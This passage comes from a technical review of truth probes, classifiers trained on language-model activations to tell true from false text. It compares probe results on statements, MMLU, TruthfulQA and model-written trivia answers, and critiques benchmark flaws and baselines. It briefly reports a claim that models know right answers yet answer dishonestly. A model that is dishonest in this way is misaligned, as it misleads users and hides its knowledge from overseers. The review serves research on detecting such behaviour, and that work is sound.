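An AUROC of 0.52 would pass this test. It would even be statistically significant, because with 2,850 right and 2,850 wrong answers, the standard error of AUROC under pure guessing is about 0.008. But it would be useless for deciding which answers to trust. The mass-mean probe's AUROC of 0.58 on the model with random weights would also pass, although that model has no learned information.

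A stricter baseline is the performance of a classifier that uses only the words. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) proposes training such a classifier on short word sequences from the probe's training set and testing it on the same target as the probe. The paper applied this baseline to the transfers between statement sets that Marks and Tegmark had published, and their probes did substantially better than the word-only classifier.

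BoolQ shows why a similar check matters for questions. Suppose "yes" is the correct answer to 60% of the questions. After the flipping, 60% of the true texts end in "yes", but only 40% of the false ones do. A probe that gives every "yes" a higher score than every "no" then has an AUROC of

0.6 × 0.6 + ½ × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.60,

where the second term counts ties as half. It gets there without using the passage or the question.

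Poulis and colleagues consider the MMLU and TriviaQA results weaker than those for compound statements. They list the wide range of subjects, ambiguous questions, and the amount of processing a question requires as possible causes. Their experiments address the last cause. A probe trained on counting statements about two cities, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", had an AUROC of only 0.57 on statements about five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the information was present but along a different direction.

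This shows that probes can fail to transfer to harder tasks even when every text is a statement about cities, although Poulis and colleagues point out that the harder statements were also longer. Difficulty may not be the main problem with MMLU, where the format changes as well. The chat-template test in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* changed only the markup around easy statements. Its AUROC values were 0.92 and 0.99, compared with about 0.98 for a probe used on the kind of text it was trained on, so the new markup lowered performance little or not at all. Bao and colleagues changed facts, difficulty and format together, so their results cannot separate the effects of the three. Putting the easy city facts into lettered questions would separate them.

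### Did statements really beat questions as training data?

In a follow-up experiment, Bao and colleagues trained new probes on a random 70% of the MMLU texts and tested them on the remaining 30%. These in-format probes generally had a lower AUROC than the probes trained only on statements. This is the paper's most surprising result, because the in-format probes were trained on the same subjects, layout and answer letters as the test texts.

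The amount of training data may be the cause. The probe trains on 70 per cent of 5,700 texts, or 3,990, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. When there are fewer examples than numbers per example, a linear probe can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. Perfect training accuracy is therefore not evidence that the probe has found truth.

Having few examples is not fatal by itself. Poulis and colleagues used just 1,116 statements about cities with activations of the same size, and their probes were almost perfect on new cities. What matters is how strong the truth signal is compared with the noise, and a simplified model of the mass-mean probe makes this concrete. Suppose the n training examples are independent and half of them are true, and that each of the d numbers in an activation varies with standard deviation σ within each class. The two class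 averages then contain random errors, and the squared length of the error in their difference is on average

4dσ² / n.

For d = 4,096 and n = 3,990 this is about 4.1σ². If the true distance between the class averages is Δ, the cosine between the estimated direction and the right one is roughly

cos θ = Δ / √(Δ² + 4dσ²/n).

For a weak signal with Δ = σ, the ideal direction would give an AUROC of 0.76, but the estimated direction has a cosine of only 0.44 with it and gets about 0.62. With a strong signal of Δ = 8σ, even 1,116 examples give a cosine of 0.90 and an AUROC close to 1. Real activations are messier, but the calculation shows how 4,000 examples can be plenty for city facts and too few for exam questions.

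MMLU labels are also less useful for training. The label records whether an option is correct, but if the model has not learned the answer, its activations may contain nothing that corresponds to the label. Such examples add noise. This is less of a problem with statements like "The city of Paris is in France", which the model has almost certainly learned.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) provide some support for this in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. They trained and tested probes on question-answer pairs from MMLU, using the instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model. The probes' AUROC was higher on questions that the model answered correctly in the ordinary benchmark.

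Their results also show that in-format probes need not perform poorly. A SAPLMA-type network reached an AUROC of between 0.75 and 0.98 on four datasets, including MMLU. Haller and colleagues joined each question to a written-out answer, used 11 subjects and picked the best of six layers. Bao and colleagues applied the probe to an answer letter and used only layer 12, chosen because it separates statements well. That choice may favour statement-trained probes, since the best layer for lettered answers could be later.

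The way the texts were paired could have lowered accuracy further. Each question appears twice, once with a right letter and once with a wrong one. If Bao and colleagues randomly split the texts, rather than the questions, into training and test sets, about 70% of the test texts had a near-identical partner in the training set with the opposite label. A probe that had memorised features of the question would tend to give the test text its partner's label, which is always wrong. Keeping both versions of a question in the same set avoids this.

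The experiment shows that easily produced statements can train a better probe than a few thousand exam questions, but not that statements are better training data in general or that the statement-trained probe comes close to the best possible result on MMLU. Testing these claims would require increasing the number of training questions until AUROC stops rising, choosing the layer separately for each probe, and limiting one set of questions to those the model can answer.

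A low AUROC can also be due to the model rather than the probe. Haller and colleagues added typos and stray punctuation to their texts, changed the word order and translated them into other languages. They trained a new probe on each altered version, so no probe had to transfer from one version to another. AUROC still fell as the texts became less like ordinary writing, and for the main model it fell most steeply on MMLU. In such cases the activations separate true from false less well, and no choice of training statements can fully make up for that.

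### Filtering a model's answers

Bao and colleagues also used the support vector machine to filter a model's answers. Llama-3.1-8B answered TriviaQA questions after seeing 20 examples, and 55.29% of its answers were correct. They kept only the answers to which the support vector machine gave a probability above 0.5, which was 80.26% of the total. Of these, 64.06% were correct, an increase of almost nine percentage points.

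These three figures can be used to calculate how often the probe accepted right and wrong answers. The calculation below is not in the paper and scales the figures to 10,000 answers. The probe accepts 8,026, of which 64.06%, or 5,141, are correct. The other cells follow by subtraction.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 5,141 | 388 | 5,529 |
| Wrong answers | 2,885 | 1,586 | 4,471 |
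| Total | 8,026 | 1,974 | 10,000 |

The probe accepts 5,141 of 5,529 correct answers, or about 93%, but rejects only 1,586 of 4,471 wrong ones, or about 35%. Its overall accuracy is 67%, compared with 55% for accepting every answer. About 80% of the answers it rejects are wrong, but so are more than a third of those it accepts, so a rejection is much more informative than an acceptance.

The probe accepts 80% of the answers when only 55% are correct, but this doesn't show that it is badly calibrated. A well-calibrated probe could give many answers a probability of 0.6, and at a threshold of 0.5 it would accept all of them. A user who cares more about avoiding wrong answers than about keeping correct ones should raise the threshold.

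The same numbers give a rough idea of the missing AUROC. AUROC is also the area under a curve that plots the share of correct answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted, as the threshold moves from high to low. This threshold gives one point on the curve, at 0.93 and 0.65. Straight lines from that point to the two ends of the curve enclose an area of

(0.93 + 0.35) / 2 = 0.64.

If the curve lies above these lines, as is usual, AUROC is at least 0.64, which is clearly better than guessing. One point isn't enough to determine how much higher the true value is.

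Part of the gain may come from recognising hard questions. With 20 sampled answers per question, easy questions contribute mostly correct answers and hard ones mostly wrong answers, so a probe could improve the average by rejecting every answer to the hard questions. Orgad and colleagues showed that activations contain information about a question's difficulty before the model answers it. Ranking the answers to each question separately would remove this effect. Bao and colleagues also do not compare the probe with simpler filters, such as keeping the model's most frequent answer. Servedio and colleagues, who tested probes on more plausible falsehoods, were less optimistic about transfer to model-generated text.

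### Transfer among 18 datasets

Bao and colleagues started from one kind of training data, while *How well do truth probes generalise?* (mishajw, 2024) compared probes trained on 18 datasets. For each dataset, mishajw used eight ways of finding a direction at each of ten layers of Llama-2-13b-chat, which gave 1,440 linear probes. mishajw trained each probe on up to 400 questions and tested it on all 18 datasets.

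The datasets come from three earlier papers, and each family has its own style of prompt:

- Eight come from *Discovering Latent Knowledge*. They are tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a film review is positive or which topic a news article belongs to.
- Five come from *Representation Engineering*. They are multiple-choice questions on science, common sense and reading, with the answer written out. Each prompt then ends in "The probability of the answer being plausible is".
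- Five come from *The Geometry of Truth*. They are simple statements about cities, Spanish translations and number comparisons, plus pairs of city facts joined by "and" or "or".

Because some datasets are much harder than others, mishajw reports "recovered accuracy" and not plain accuracy. For each test dataset, the study finds the best probe trained on that same dataset and uses its accuracy as the reference. A transferred probe's recovered accuracy is

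recovered accuracy = accuracy of the transferred probe / reference accuracy,

with a maximum of 100%. If the best in-format probe gets 80% and a transferred probe gets 72%, the recovered accuracy is 90%.

Recovered accuracy makes transfer look better than it is. On a dataset with two equally common answers, guessing is 50% accurate, so a probe that does no better than guessing still recovers 62.5% of a reference accuracy of 80%. The transferred probe in the example achieves (72 − 50) / (80 − 50), or 73%, of the reference's gain over guessing. One commenter asked whether a random probe would recover 100%. mishajw replied that the reference is the best result from all methods on that dataset, so a random probe would do poorly against it. That answers the commenter's question, but a high recovered accuracy still means little where the reference is close to guessing.

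Probes from layer 9 or earlier did poorly. From layer 13 onwards, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80% of the accuracy on average. The best, a mass-mean probe at layer 21, recovered 92.8%. It was trained on dbpedia_14, a set of encyclopaedia texts to sort by topic, rather than on statements. mishajw chose it by comparing all the probes on validation data from the same 18 datasets, so it could do worse on an entirely new dataset. Neighbouring choices of layer and method did nearly as well, so its result is less likely to be luck. In a separate check on misconception questions, most of the probes that transferred well seemed to detect more than how likely a text is.

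The probing method made little difference, except that the mass-mean probe with a correction for the covariance of the activations did better on the dataset it was trained on and clearly worse on others. Samuel Marks, co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, wrote in the comments that he had found the same. This supports Marks and Tegmark's choice to leave out the correction when applying a probe to a new format.

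When mishajw grouped datasets by how well probes transferred between them, the groups matched the three dataset families, which correspond to the papers the datasets came from.

| Family | As training data for other datasets | As a target for probes from other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| *Discovering Latent Knowledge* | Best | Best |
| *Representation Engineering* | Middle | Worst |
| *The Geometry of Truth* | Worst | Middle |

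Probes trained on simple statements thus transferred worst, though simple statements were not the hardest data to transfer to. This suggests that a probe trained on statements can learn the style of its training prompts along with truth. mishajw suggests that probes from two of the families overfit to the token at which the text becomes true or false. In the *Representation Engineering* prompts, several words follow that token, so the probe reads a different position.

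Marks suggested that his statements may also have done poorly because mishajw had merged each of the three basic statement sets with its negated version. In Marks's experiments with a model of this size, adding negated statements to the training data helped with other negated statements but usually made transfer to affirmative ones slightly worse. For example, a probe trained on affirmative city statements did better on Spanish translations than one trained on both affirmative and negated city statements.

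The result for statements that join two city facts with "and" fits this explanation. That set had no negated versions mixed in, and it was the best training data of all 18 sets. A low reference accuracy doesn't account for its ranking, since the reference accuracy on that set was 99.3%. But the statements with "or" also had no negated versions, and they did much worse. Marks said that the "or" set had never worked well with the others and that he did not know why. He presented his explanation as a guess, and repeating the comparison with affirmative statements alone would be enough to test it.

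Negated statements are still worth including in the training data, since probes trained without them often fail on negations. The drawback of including them may also shrink in more capable models, since Marks reported that probes transferred better as Llama-2 models grew from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

The study left open whether training on several datasets at once would help. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, found that it does. With Llama-2-7b-chat, they first trained a logistic regression probe on a single question set, TruthfulQA. Its accuracy was 82% on new questions from that set, but averaged only 54% across eight other datasets. They then trained on more than 40 datasets and tested on kinds of task not in the training data, and accuracy rose to about 70%.

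The variety of the training data mattered more than the amount. An average of ten examples per dataset was enough for good results, and Liu and colleagues saw no significant gain from using more than 800. This suggests adding a few labelled examples from many question formats to a statement-trained probe's training data before collecting thousands more statements. Even the probe with the most varied training reached only about 70% on the eight datasets, compared with 63% from asking the same model directly whether an answer was correct.

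## Results on questions about common misconceptions

A probe can do well on trivia and still fail on questions whose wrong answers are widely believed. The usual test for this is TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions on subjects such as health, law, proverbs and conspiracy theories. It is hard for probes trained on statements because almost every true statement in their training data is also widely believed.

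### How TruthfulQA works

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) designed *TruthfulQA* to elicit imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a model gives because people often write them. When asked "What happens if you smash a mirror?", the largest GPT-3 model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck, while a smaller version answered that the mirror will shatter into a million pieces.

TruthfulQA contains 817 questions that were written with the expectation that some people would get them wrong. The first 437 are those left after dropping questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. The other 380 were written afterwards and not tested on the model. Each question comes with several true and false reference answers and a source, such as a Wikipedia page. The standard is literal truth, so "Libras have friendly personalities" counts as false. An answer is truthful if it asserts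 nothing false, so "No comment" counts as truthful.

In the main task, the model writes its own answer and a person judges whether it is true. GPT-judge, a version of GPT-3 that Lin and colleagues trained on such judgements, can replace the person. It was 90% to 96% accurate on answers from models not in its training data. In 2021, the best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones.

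The multiple-choice task needs no judge. In the version known as MC1, each question has one true answer and usually four or five false ones, and the model scores a point if it gives the true one the highest probability. The MC2 version uses all the reference answers and computes the true answers' share of the total probability:

MC2 = Σ_true p(a | q) / Σ_all p(a | q).

If the true answers have a total probability of 0.02 and the false ones 0.06, the score is 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25.

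To test a probe on MC1, a researcher replaces the probability with the probe's score for each question-answer pair and takes the highest-scoring answer as the probe's choice, which requires no threshold.

### True, widely believed or likely to be written

"The city of Paris is in France" is true, nearly everyone believes it, and it is the kind of sentence people write. If these three properties always occur together in the training statements, a probe can fit the labels by learning any one of them. High accuracy on new statements of the same kind doesn't show which one it learned.

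Levinstein and Herrmann argue that even if language models have beliefs, existing probes are unlikely to detect them, both for conceptual reasons and because the probes perform poorly on negations. Marks and Tegmark cite them when discussing their own work's limitations. They write that they cannot distinguish truth from closely related features, such as "commonly believed" or "verifiable", because their statements are simple and uncontroversial. In an appendix, they add "statements which educated people believe" to the list.

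Marks and Tegmark's data can, however, be used to distinguish truth from likely text. As a control, they trained probes on nonfactual text that ended in either the most likely or the 100th most likely next token, according to LLaMA-13B. These probes were accurate on Spanish translations, where truth and log probability correlate at 0.95, but did worse than chance on some of the datasets where true statements tend to be less likely than false ones. Common belief is harder to rule out with negated statements, because belief and truth still agree on them. Hardly anyone believes, for example, that Paris is not in France.

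Misconceptions separate the two. Suppose a probe's score has one part that follows truth and another that follows common belief:

s = aT + bB + noise.

T is 1 for a true text and 0 for a false one, and B is 1 for a widely believed text and 0 otherwise. On simple facts, T and B are equal, so the average gap between true and false texts is a + b. On a misconception question, the right answer has T = 1 and B = 0, while the wrong one has T = 0 and B = 1, so the gap is a − b.

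| Probe | Gap on simple facts | AUROC | Gap on misconceptions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly truth (a = 3, b = 1) | 4 | 0.92 | 2 | 0.76 |
| Mostly belief (a = 1, b = 3) | 4 | 0.92 | −2 | 0.24 |

The AUROC values assume normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2. Although the two probes look identical on simple facts, only one is useful on misconceptions, where the other does worse than guessing.

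Real misconceptions are less clear-cut, since many people know that a broken mirror brings no bad luck. Even a perfect score on TruthfulQA would not show that a probe detects truth rather than what educated people believe, because Lin and colleagues compare their standard of truth to that of Wikipedia and scientific articles.

The benchmark also separates truth from likelihood less sharply than its design suggests. Liu and colleagues classified TruthfulQA answers with 56% accuracy using the average log probability per token from Llama-2-7b-chat. Truth and likelihood are therefore almost unrelated on this benchmark for this model, whereas they conflict on negated statements. A probe that followed only likelihood would do little better than guessing, so any clearly better result suggests that the probe follows something else.

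This could be different for newer models. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 post by the benchmark's creators, reports that larger models no longer do worse on it. A model that has learned to correct misconceptions may well give the correction a higher probability than the myth. It is therefore worth checking how well a model's log probabilities alone pick out the true answers before using TruthfulQA to rule out that a probe is tracking likelihood.

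### Directions learned from other data

"Representation Engineering" (2023) introduced an approach of the same name for reading and changing concepts in a model's activations, and tested directions from three small sources on TruthfulQA. Its method, linear artificial tomography (LAT), puts each example into a prompt that asks about truthfulness and takes the activation at the last token. It then finds the direction along which the differences between pairs of activations vary most. This step uses no labels, but a few labelled examples are needed to choose the layer and to decide which end of the direction means "true".

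The first source was 50 science exam questions, the second was five question-answer pairs that LLaMA-2-Chat-13B wrote, and the third was the six sample questions from TruthfulQA's standard prompt, to which the same model added false answers. The table gives accuracy on MC1, where random guessing would score a little over 20%.

| Way of choosing the answer | LLaMA-2-Chat 7B | LLaMA-2-Chat 13B | LLaMA-2-Chat 70B |
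|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable answer | 31.0% | 35.9% | 29.9% |
| Model's own rating | 32.2% | 50.3% | 59.2% |
| LAT, exam questions | 55.0% | 49.6% | 65.9% |
| LAT, made-up examples | 58.9% | 53.1% | 69.8% |
| LAT, sample questions | 58.2% | 54.2% | 69.8% |

To get the model's own rating, the researchers prompted it to describe how truthful each answer was, using one of seven expressions. They gave each expression a value from −1 to 1 and averaged the values, weighting each by the probability the model gave to that expression.

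In the 70B model, the directions were more than twice as accurate as picking the most probable answer, so they measured something other than likelihood. Their advantage over the model's own rating was smaller and less consistent. In the 13B model, the direction from exam questions did slightly worse than the rating, and its accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points across 15 runs.

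The data don't establish the researchers' conclusion that the models often know the right answer and are dishonest when they prefer another. A model can represent a familiar myth as false and still give its wording a high probability, because the probability of an answer partly reflects how often people write such a sentence.

The results are encouraging but indirect evidence for statement-trained probes. All three sources consisted of questions with answers, and the prompts asked about truthfulness in both training and testing. The results show that a direction can transfer from ordinary questions to misleading ones, but they do not test transfer from statements to questions.

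The comparison of probes trained on 18 datasets is closer to this report's question, because some of those datasets contain plain statements. It included a check on TruthfulQA with Llama-2-13b-chat. Of the probes that recovered more than 80% of the reference accuracy on other datasets, 94.6% measured something beyond likelihood. That result is less impressive than it sounds, because likelihood is easy to beat on TruthfulQA. Many of the probes also did worse than prompting the model to rate the answers itself, which gets only 50.3% on MC1 with this model.

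The 94.6% figure also combines probes from all 18 datasets. Plain statements were the worst training data in that comparison, so probably few of the probes that passed the 80% mark were trained on them. In the discussion below the study, its author doubted that TruthfulQA could separate truth from what people think, and Samuel Marks agreed.

More recent studies of statement-trained probes, such as Bao et al. and Poulis et al., have mostly tested them on data other than TruthfulQA. There is no separate TruthfulQA result for probes trained only on plain statements, with true and false statements balanced across affirmative and negated forms.

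Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested whether probes follow truth or what the user expects to read. They placed true and false statements after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. This made the false statements the expected ones, so the true statements were labeled as lies. With these labels, a probe that followed only truth would have an AUROC near 0, and one that followed only expectation would have an AUROC near 1. Probes trained on ordinary facts in Llama 3.3 70B got about 0.55, so they followed neither consistently. Expected falsehoods differ from widely believed ones, but the result shows that a probe with nearly perfect scores on simple facts may not measure truth alone.

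### Probes trained on TruthfulQA

Several studies have instead trained probes on TruthfulQA. Liu and colleagues' logistic regression probe, trained this way, was 82% accurate on new TruthfulQA questions but averaged only 54% on eight other datasets. Its accuracy on those datasets ranged from 46.5% on a task about causes and effects to 62.3% on choosing the end of a story. A mass-mean probe's accuracy fell from 77% to 51% in the same comparison.

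This is probably because the patterns learned from TruthfulQA are of little use elsewhere, not because the probes are too simple. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model on TruthfulQA to judge whether answers were correct, which allows far more flexibility than training a probe, and its accuracy also fell, from 79.5% to 56.5%.

The threshold may account for part of the drop. Liu and colleagues classify an answer as correct if θ · h is at least 0, and they don't adjust this threshold for the new dataset. The mass-mean probe's accuracy was between 49.6% and 53.1% on all eight datasets, as would happen if it put nearly every text in the same class. Its AUROC could be considerably higher than these accuracies.

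Still, the threshold can't explain every failure of this kind. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) also found widespread failures of transfer between tasks, using AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Most pairs of probe directions were nearly orthogonal. In contrast, *Steering When Necessary* (2025) found that a classifier and steering vectors from TruthfulQA improved results on two sets of factual questions.

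These results do not establish whether probes trained on statements work on TruthfulQA. The eight test sets used by Liu and colleagues contain short answers, summaries and sentence completions, but none is a set of true and false statements, so their experiment did not test transfer between TruthfulQA and statements in either direction.

How well probes transfer from TruthfulQA to other data does not determine how well they transfer in the other direction. A probe trained on TruthfulQA can use any feature that distinguishes right from wrong answers in that benchmark, such as an opening "No", though that feature may be useless on other data. Training on statements does not reward using this feature if negated statements in the training data are true as often as affirmative ones. Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on statements did better on exam questions than probes trained on those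 questions, which shows how uneven transfer can be.

Another reason is geometric. The angle between two directions is the same in either order, but AUROC also depends on how much the test data vary along the probe's direction. Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary cosine similarity between probes explained 56% of the variation in AUROC across pairs of datasets, while a cosine weighted by the covariance of the test data explained 98%. Because the weights come from the test data, the same two directions can be similar on one dataset and dissimilar on the other.

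### Faults in the benchmark

Some of TruthfulQA's labels are open to dispute. Lin and colleagues showed an outside researcher 100 questions, each with one true and one false answer, and the researcher disagreed with 7% of the labels. A second person answered 250 questions with internet access, and Lin and colleagues marked 6% of that person's answers as false. They suspect that both people made mistakes, so the labels' real error rate may be lower.

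Wrong labels limit the score that even a perfect probe can reach. If 7% of the labels in each class are wrong at random, its AUROC is

0.93² + ½ × (2 × 0.93 × 0.07) = 0.93,

where the second term covers pairs in which exactly one label is wrong. In those pairs both answers are really true or both are really false, so the probe can only guess which should rank higher. Sadeghi and Becker's probes, trained on TruthfulQA itself, had an AUROC of at least 0.957. Either fewer than 7% of the labels are wrong, or the probes learned some of the benchmark's own conventions, such as counting "I have no comment" as a true answer. A statement-trained probe can't learn such conventions, because its training data contain nothing like them.

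Other labels can go out of date. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025), Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja examined 256 questions and found 19 that lacked a date the answer depends on. For about 15 of these, the answer could plausibly change. One is whether more than 20% of Americans have passports. If the answer changes, a probe on a newer model can lose points because the model's knowledge is more recent than the label. This affects at most about 6% of the results.

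A more serious fault of the original multiple-choice version is that the options can reveal the correct answer. For the question of what "Puff the Magic Dragon" is really about, one option is smoking weed and another is smoking marijuana. Only one option can be correct, so both must be wrong. In other questions, the correct answer is the only one that doesn't resemble the rest. TurnTrout estimates that combining these two tricks would give 79.6% accuracy without seeing the question. An implementation that used the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro to compare the options got about 67%, while guessing gets 22%.

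This could inflate a probe's score if the prompt lists all the options, because the activations may contain information about which one stands out. If the model processes each answer separately after the question, as in the "Q: ... A: ..." format, it can't compare them. Repeated options still affect an AUROC computed over all the answers together, because a myth with five wordings counts five times.

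The benchmark's creators responded with a binary version, which pairs one true answer with one false answer that expresses the misconception. They tried to keep the two similar in format and length. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* reports that nearly all models scored higher on this version than on the old one, which the creators take as a sign that models had not been exploiting the extra options. This evidence is rather weak, because guessing gets 50% with two options and much less with five or six.

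The binary version removes the clues that come from comparing many options, but not those in the wording of each answer. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression on six features of the answers in the binary version's 790 pairs: two negation features, hedging, word count, average token length and vocabulary variety. Without the question or any information about meaning, the classifier reached 68.9% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.715 on new pairs. Leaving out the two negation features lowered AUROC to 0.592.

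The importance of negation is no accident, since "No" is often the right response to a misconception. *Judging by the Cover* reports that 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. A probe that only preferred such answers would have an AUROC of

0.5 + (0.25 − 0.06) / 2 = 0.595,

while one that marked them down would get 0.405. The second case is a real risk for probes trained on affirmative statements, since those from early layers can rank negated statements the wrong way round. On TruthfulQA, such a probe could do badly because of the word "not" and look as if it had learned common belief.

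A classifier can do even better with the full wording of the answers. Namjoo and colleagues cite a result from *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), in which a language model fine-tuned to choose between the two answers was right 83% of the time without seeing the question. Some of this accuracy reflects factual knowledge rather than cues in the wording, because many answers are complete sentences, such as "Coughing can help stop a heart attack", that a model can identify as false without the question.

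To reduce the clues from wording, Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that contributed most to them. The remaining 476 pairs form TruthfulQA-476, on which the six features have an AUROC of only 0.528. They also had a language model generate 131 new misconception questions, which they checked by hand. In these questions the clues are reversed, so the false answer has the negation, hedging or extra length. Four of the five classifiers they list did worse than guessing on the new questions after training on the full binary version of TruthfulQA. A classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B scored 26.7%, and training it on TruthfulQA-476 instead raised this to 45.0%.

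These results make a high score less convincing for a probe trained on TruthfulQA than for one trained on statements, because training on TruthfulQA can teach a probe the benchmark's wording, which a statement-trained probe can benefit from only by coincidence. Comparing the two on the full benchmark may therefore exaggerate how much performance is lost in transfer. The reversed questions would give a fairer comparison and show whether a statement-trained probe happens to be biased towards negated or cautious answers.

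## Results on short answers the model writes itself

Most of the wrong answers in the tests so far came from researchers or benchmark creators. In practice, a probe has to catch mistakes made by the model it reads, and these tend to be more plausible. On text from two older models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, the accuracy of statement-trained probes ranged from chance to about 71%. Results were better with a newer model, but they may partly reflect which questions were hard.

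### Sentences from OPT-6.7b

Azaria and Mitchell gave OPT-6.7b a true statement from outside their training collection and let it write the next sentence, always taking the most probable word. They dropped sentences that made no factual claim. Three people used the web to check the remaining 245 sentences and labelled 48.6% true. Azaria and Mitchell then trained SAPLMA, their small neural network, on all their true and false statements and applied it to these sentences.

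| Layer | AUROC | Accuracy at threshold 0.5 | Chosen threshold | Accuracy at chosen threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.66 | 56% | 0.81 | 65% |
| 20 | 0.72 | 60% | 0.91 | 66% |
| 24 | 0.74 | 61% | 0.88 | 70% |
| 28 | 0.76 | 64% | 0.88 | 71% |
| 32 (last) | 0.76 | 62% | 0.87 | 71% |

At a threshold of 0.5, SAPLMA classified about 70% of the sentences as true, although fewer than half were. If that share holds for layer 28, the probe classified about 85% of the true sentences and 56% of the false ones as true. Azaria and Mitchell suspected that it classified any plausible sentence as true. They used 30% of the sentences to choose a new threshold and tested it on the rest. The new threshold raised accuracy at the last layer from 62% to 71%, so much of the initial loss of accuracy came from a threshold shift of the kind described earlier.

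With the new threshold, the probe did no worse on generated sentences than on template statements about an unfamiliar topic, where its average accuracy at layer 28 was 65%. The best layer was 20 for template statements and 28 for generated sentences, and Azaria and Mitchell had no explanation for the difference. Choosing the layer using template statements alone would have given 66% accuracy on the generated sentences instead of 71%.

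Only about 170 sentences were left for the final test, so the accuracy of 71% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Some labels are also debatable. The judges marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, though Azaria and Mitchell note that it is true in winter. Still, the model's activations did help, since the same network had an AUROC of only 0.60 when it used activations from BERT, an older language model that had not written the sentences. Asking GPT-4 whether each sentence was true gave an accuracy of 84%, higher than any of the probes.

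Servedio and colleagues retrained the probes, applied them to the same 245 sentences, and got nearly the same results, including an AUROC of 0.77 at layer 28. The result is reproducible, but nobody had yet shown that it held for other generated text.

### From implausible to plausible falsehoods

Servedio and colleagues then made the test harder in two stages. They first used template statements, but replaced the randomly chosen falsehoods with ones the model might plausibly produce. They measured plausibility by perplexity, which is low when the model assigns a text a high probability.

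For each fact, they put every possible value into the template and computed each sentence's perplexity. They kept the fact only if the true sentence was among the 10% with the lowest perplexity, which suggests that the model knew the fact. They then drew a false sentence from those with less than 1.1 times the true sentence's perplexity. For "Tantalum has the symbol Ta.", the original false version used "Cs" and the new one used "Tm".

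A probe trained on the original statements was moderately less accurate on the new ones. Average accuracy over the five topics fell from 83% to 74% for Llama 2-7b at layer 16, and from 72% to 65% for OPT-6.7b at layer 20. Training on the new statements instead gave 77% for Llama and 64% for OPT. Accuracy fell even though the new set kept only facts the model seemed to know, so implausible falsehoods had somewhat inflated the original results.

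### Answers to trivia questions

The second stage used answers that the models wrote themselves. The procedure had five steps:

1. Show the model ten trivia questions with full-sentence answers, followed by a new question from TriviaQA, and sample ten answers at a temperature of 1.
2. Remove duplicates and answers of fewer than five tokens.
3. Have GPT-4o mini compare each answer with the reference answer and label it 1 if correct and 0 if not.
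4. Compute the share p of correct answers to each question, and keep the question only if |p − 0.5| < 0.1.
5. Keep the answers and their labels, but drop the questions.

A question with ten distinct answers was kept only if five were correct, and a question with seven only if three or four were. One of the questions kept had "Guinevere's husband was King Arthur." among its correct answers and "Lancelot was married to Guinevere." among its wrong ones.

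Servedio and colleagues chose this filter because they assume that a model's activations can indicate whether a fact is true only if the model has some knowledge of it. A model probably lacks that knowledge if it always answers a question wrong, and there are no errors to detect if it always answers correctly. The filter left about 5,000 sentences per model, from 14 quiz websites.

They trained SAPLMA on sentences from 13 of the sites and tested it on the fourteenth, repeating this for each site. They also trained it on Azaria and Mitchell's original statements and tested it on the same answers. The table shows the average accuracy for OPT-6.7b at a threshold of 0.5.

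| Layer | Trained on the model's answers | Trained on statements |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 55.5% | 53.5% |
| 20 | 58.3% | 57.3% |
| 24 | 58.3% | 57.7% |
| 28 | 57.5% | 55.3% |
| 32 (last) | 56.7% | 53.8% |

Probes trained on statements and probes trained on answers both did only slightly better than guessing, with the statement-trained probes at most three percentage points behind. For Llama 2-7b, the answer-trained probes averaged between 56.2% and 59.4%, depending on the layer. At layer 16, both kinds averaged about 60% on the eight of fourteen sites where they can be compared.

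Transfer can explain only a small part of the failure, because a probe trained on the same kind of sentence did hardly better. The format can't explain much of it either, because most of the answers were complete sentences that could stand alone, much like the training statements. A poor threshold isn't the main problem either. Choosing the threshold on validation data slightly lowered the accuracy of the Llama probes trained on answers at every layer, and changed the accuracy of the statement-trained OPT probes by less than three points.

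The probes' scores for individual sentences were unstable. For Llama 2-7b, a probe trained on answers gave "Roquefort cheese is made from sheep's milk." a score of 0.79 and the false version with cow's milk 0.85. It gave "The milk of sheep is used to make 'Roquefort Cheese'.", which makes the same true claim as the first sentence, only 0.49. In another case, the probe scored the correct answer highest but put all the answers below the threshold. The sentence about South Korea's first Grand Prix scored 0.31 with the correct year, 2010, and 0.29 and 0.18 with two wrong years.

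Incorrect labels probably account for little of the failure. If GPT-4o mini mislabels a share e of the answers at random, a probe with a true accuracy of a will appear to have an accuracy of

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

With 10% wrong labels, an observed accuracy of 59% would mean a true accuracy of 61%. Dropping the questions could add another kind of error, because a sentence can be true and still be a wrong answer. For example, "David Soul comes from the United States" is true, but it doesn't answer which city he comes from.

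A lack of training data is harder to rule out. Several of the 5,000 sentences usually concern the same question, so they cover far fewer separate facts, and SAPLMA has about 1.1 million weights to fit. The activations may therefore contain more information than the low accuracy of the probes trained on answers suggests.

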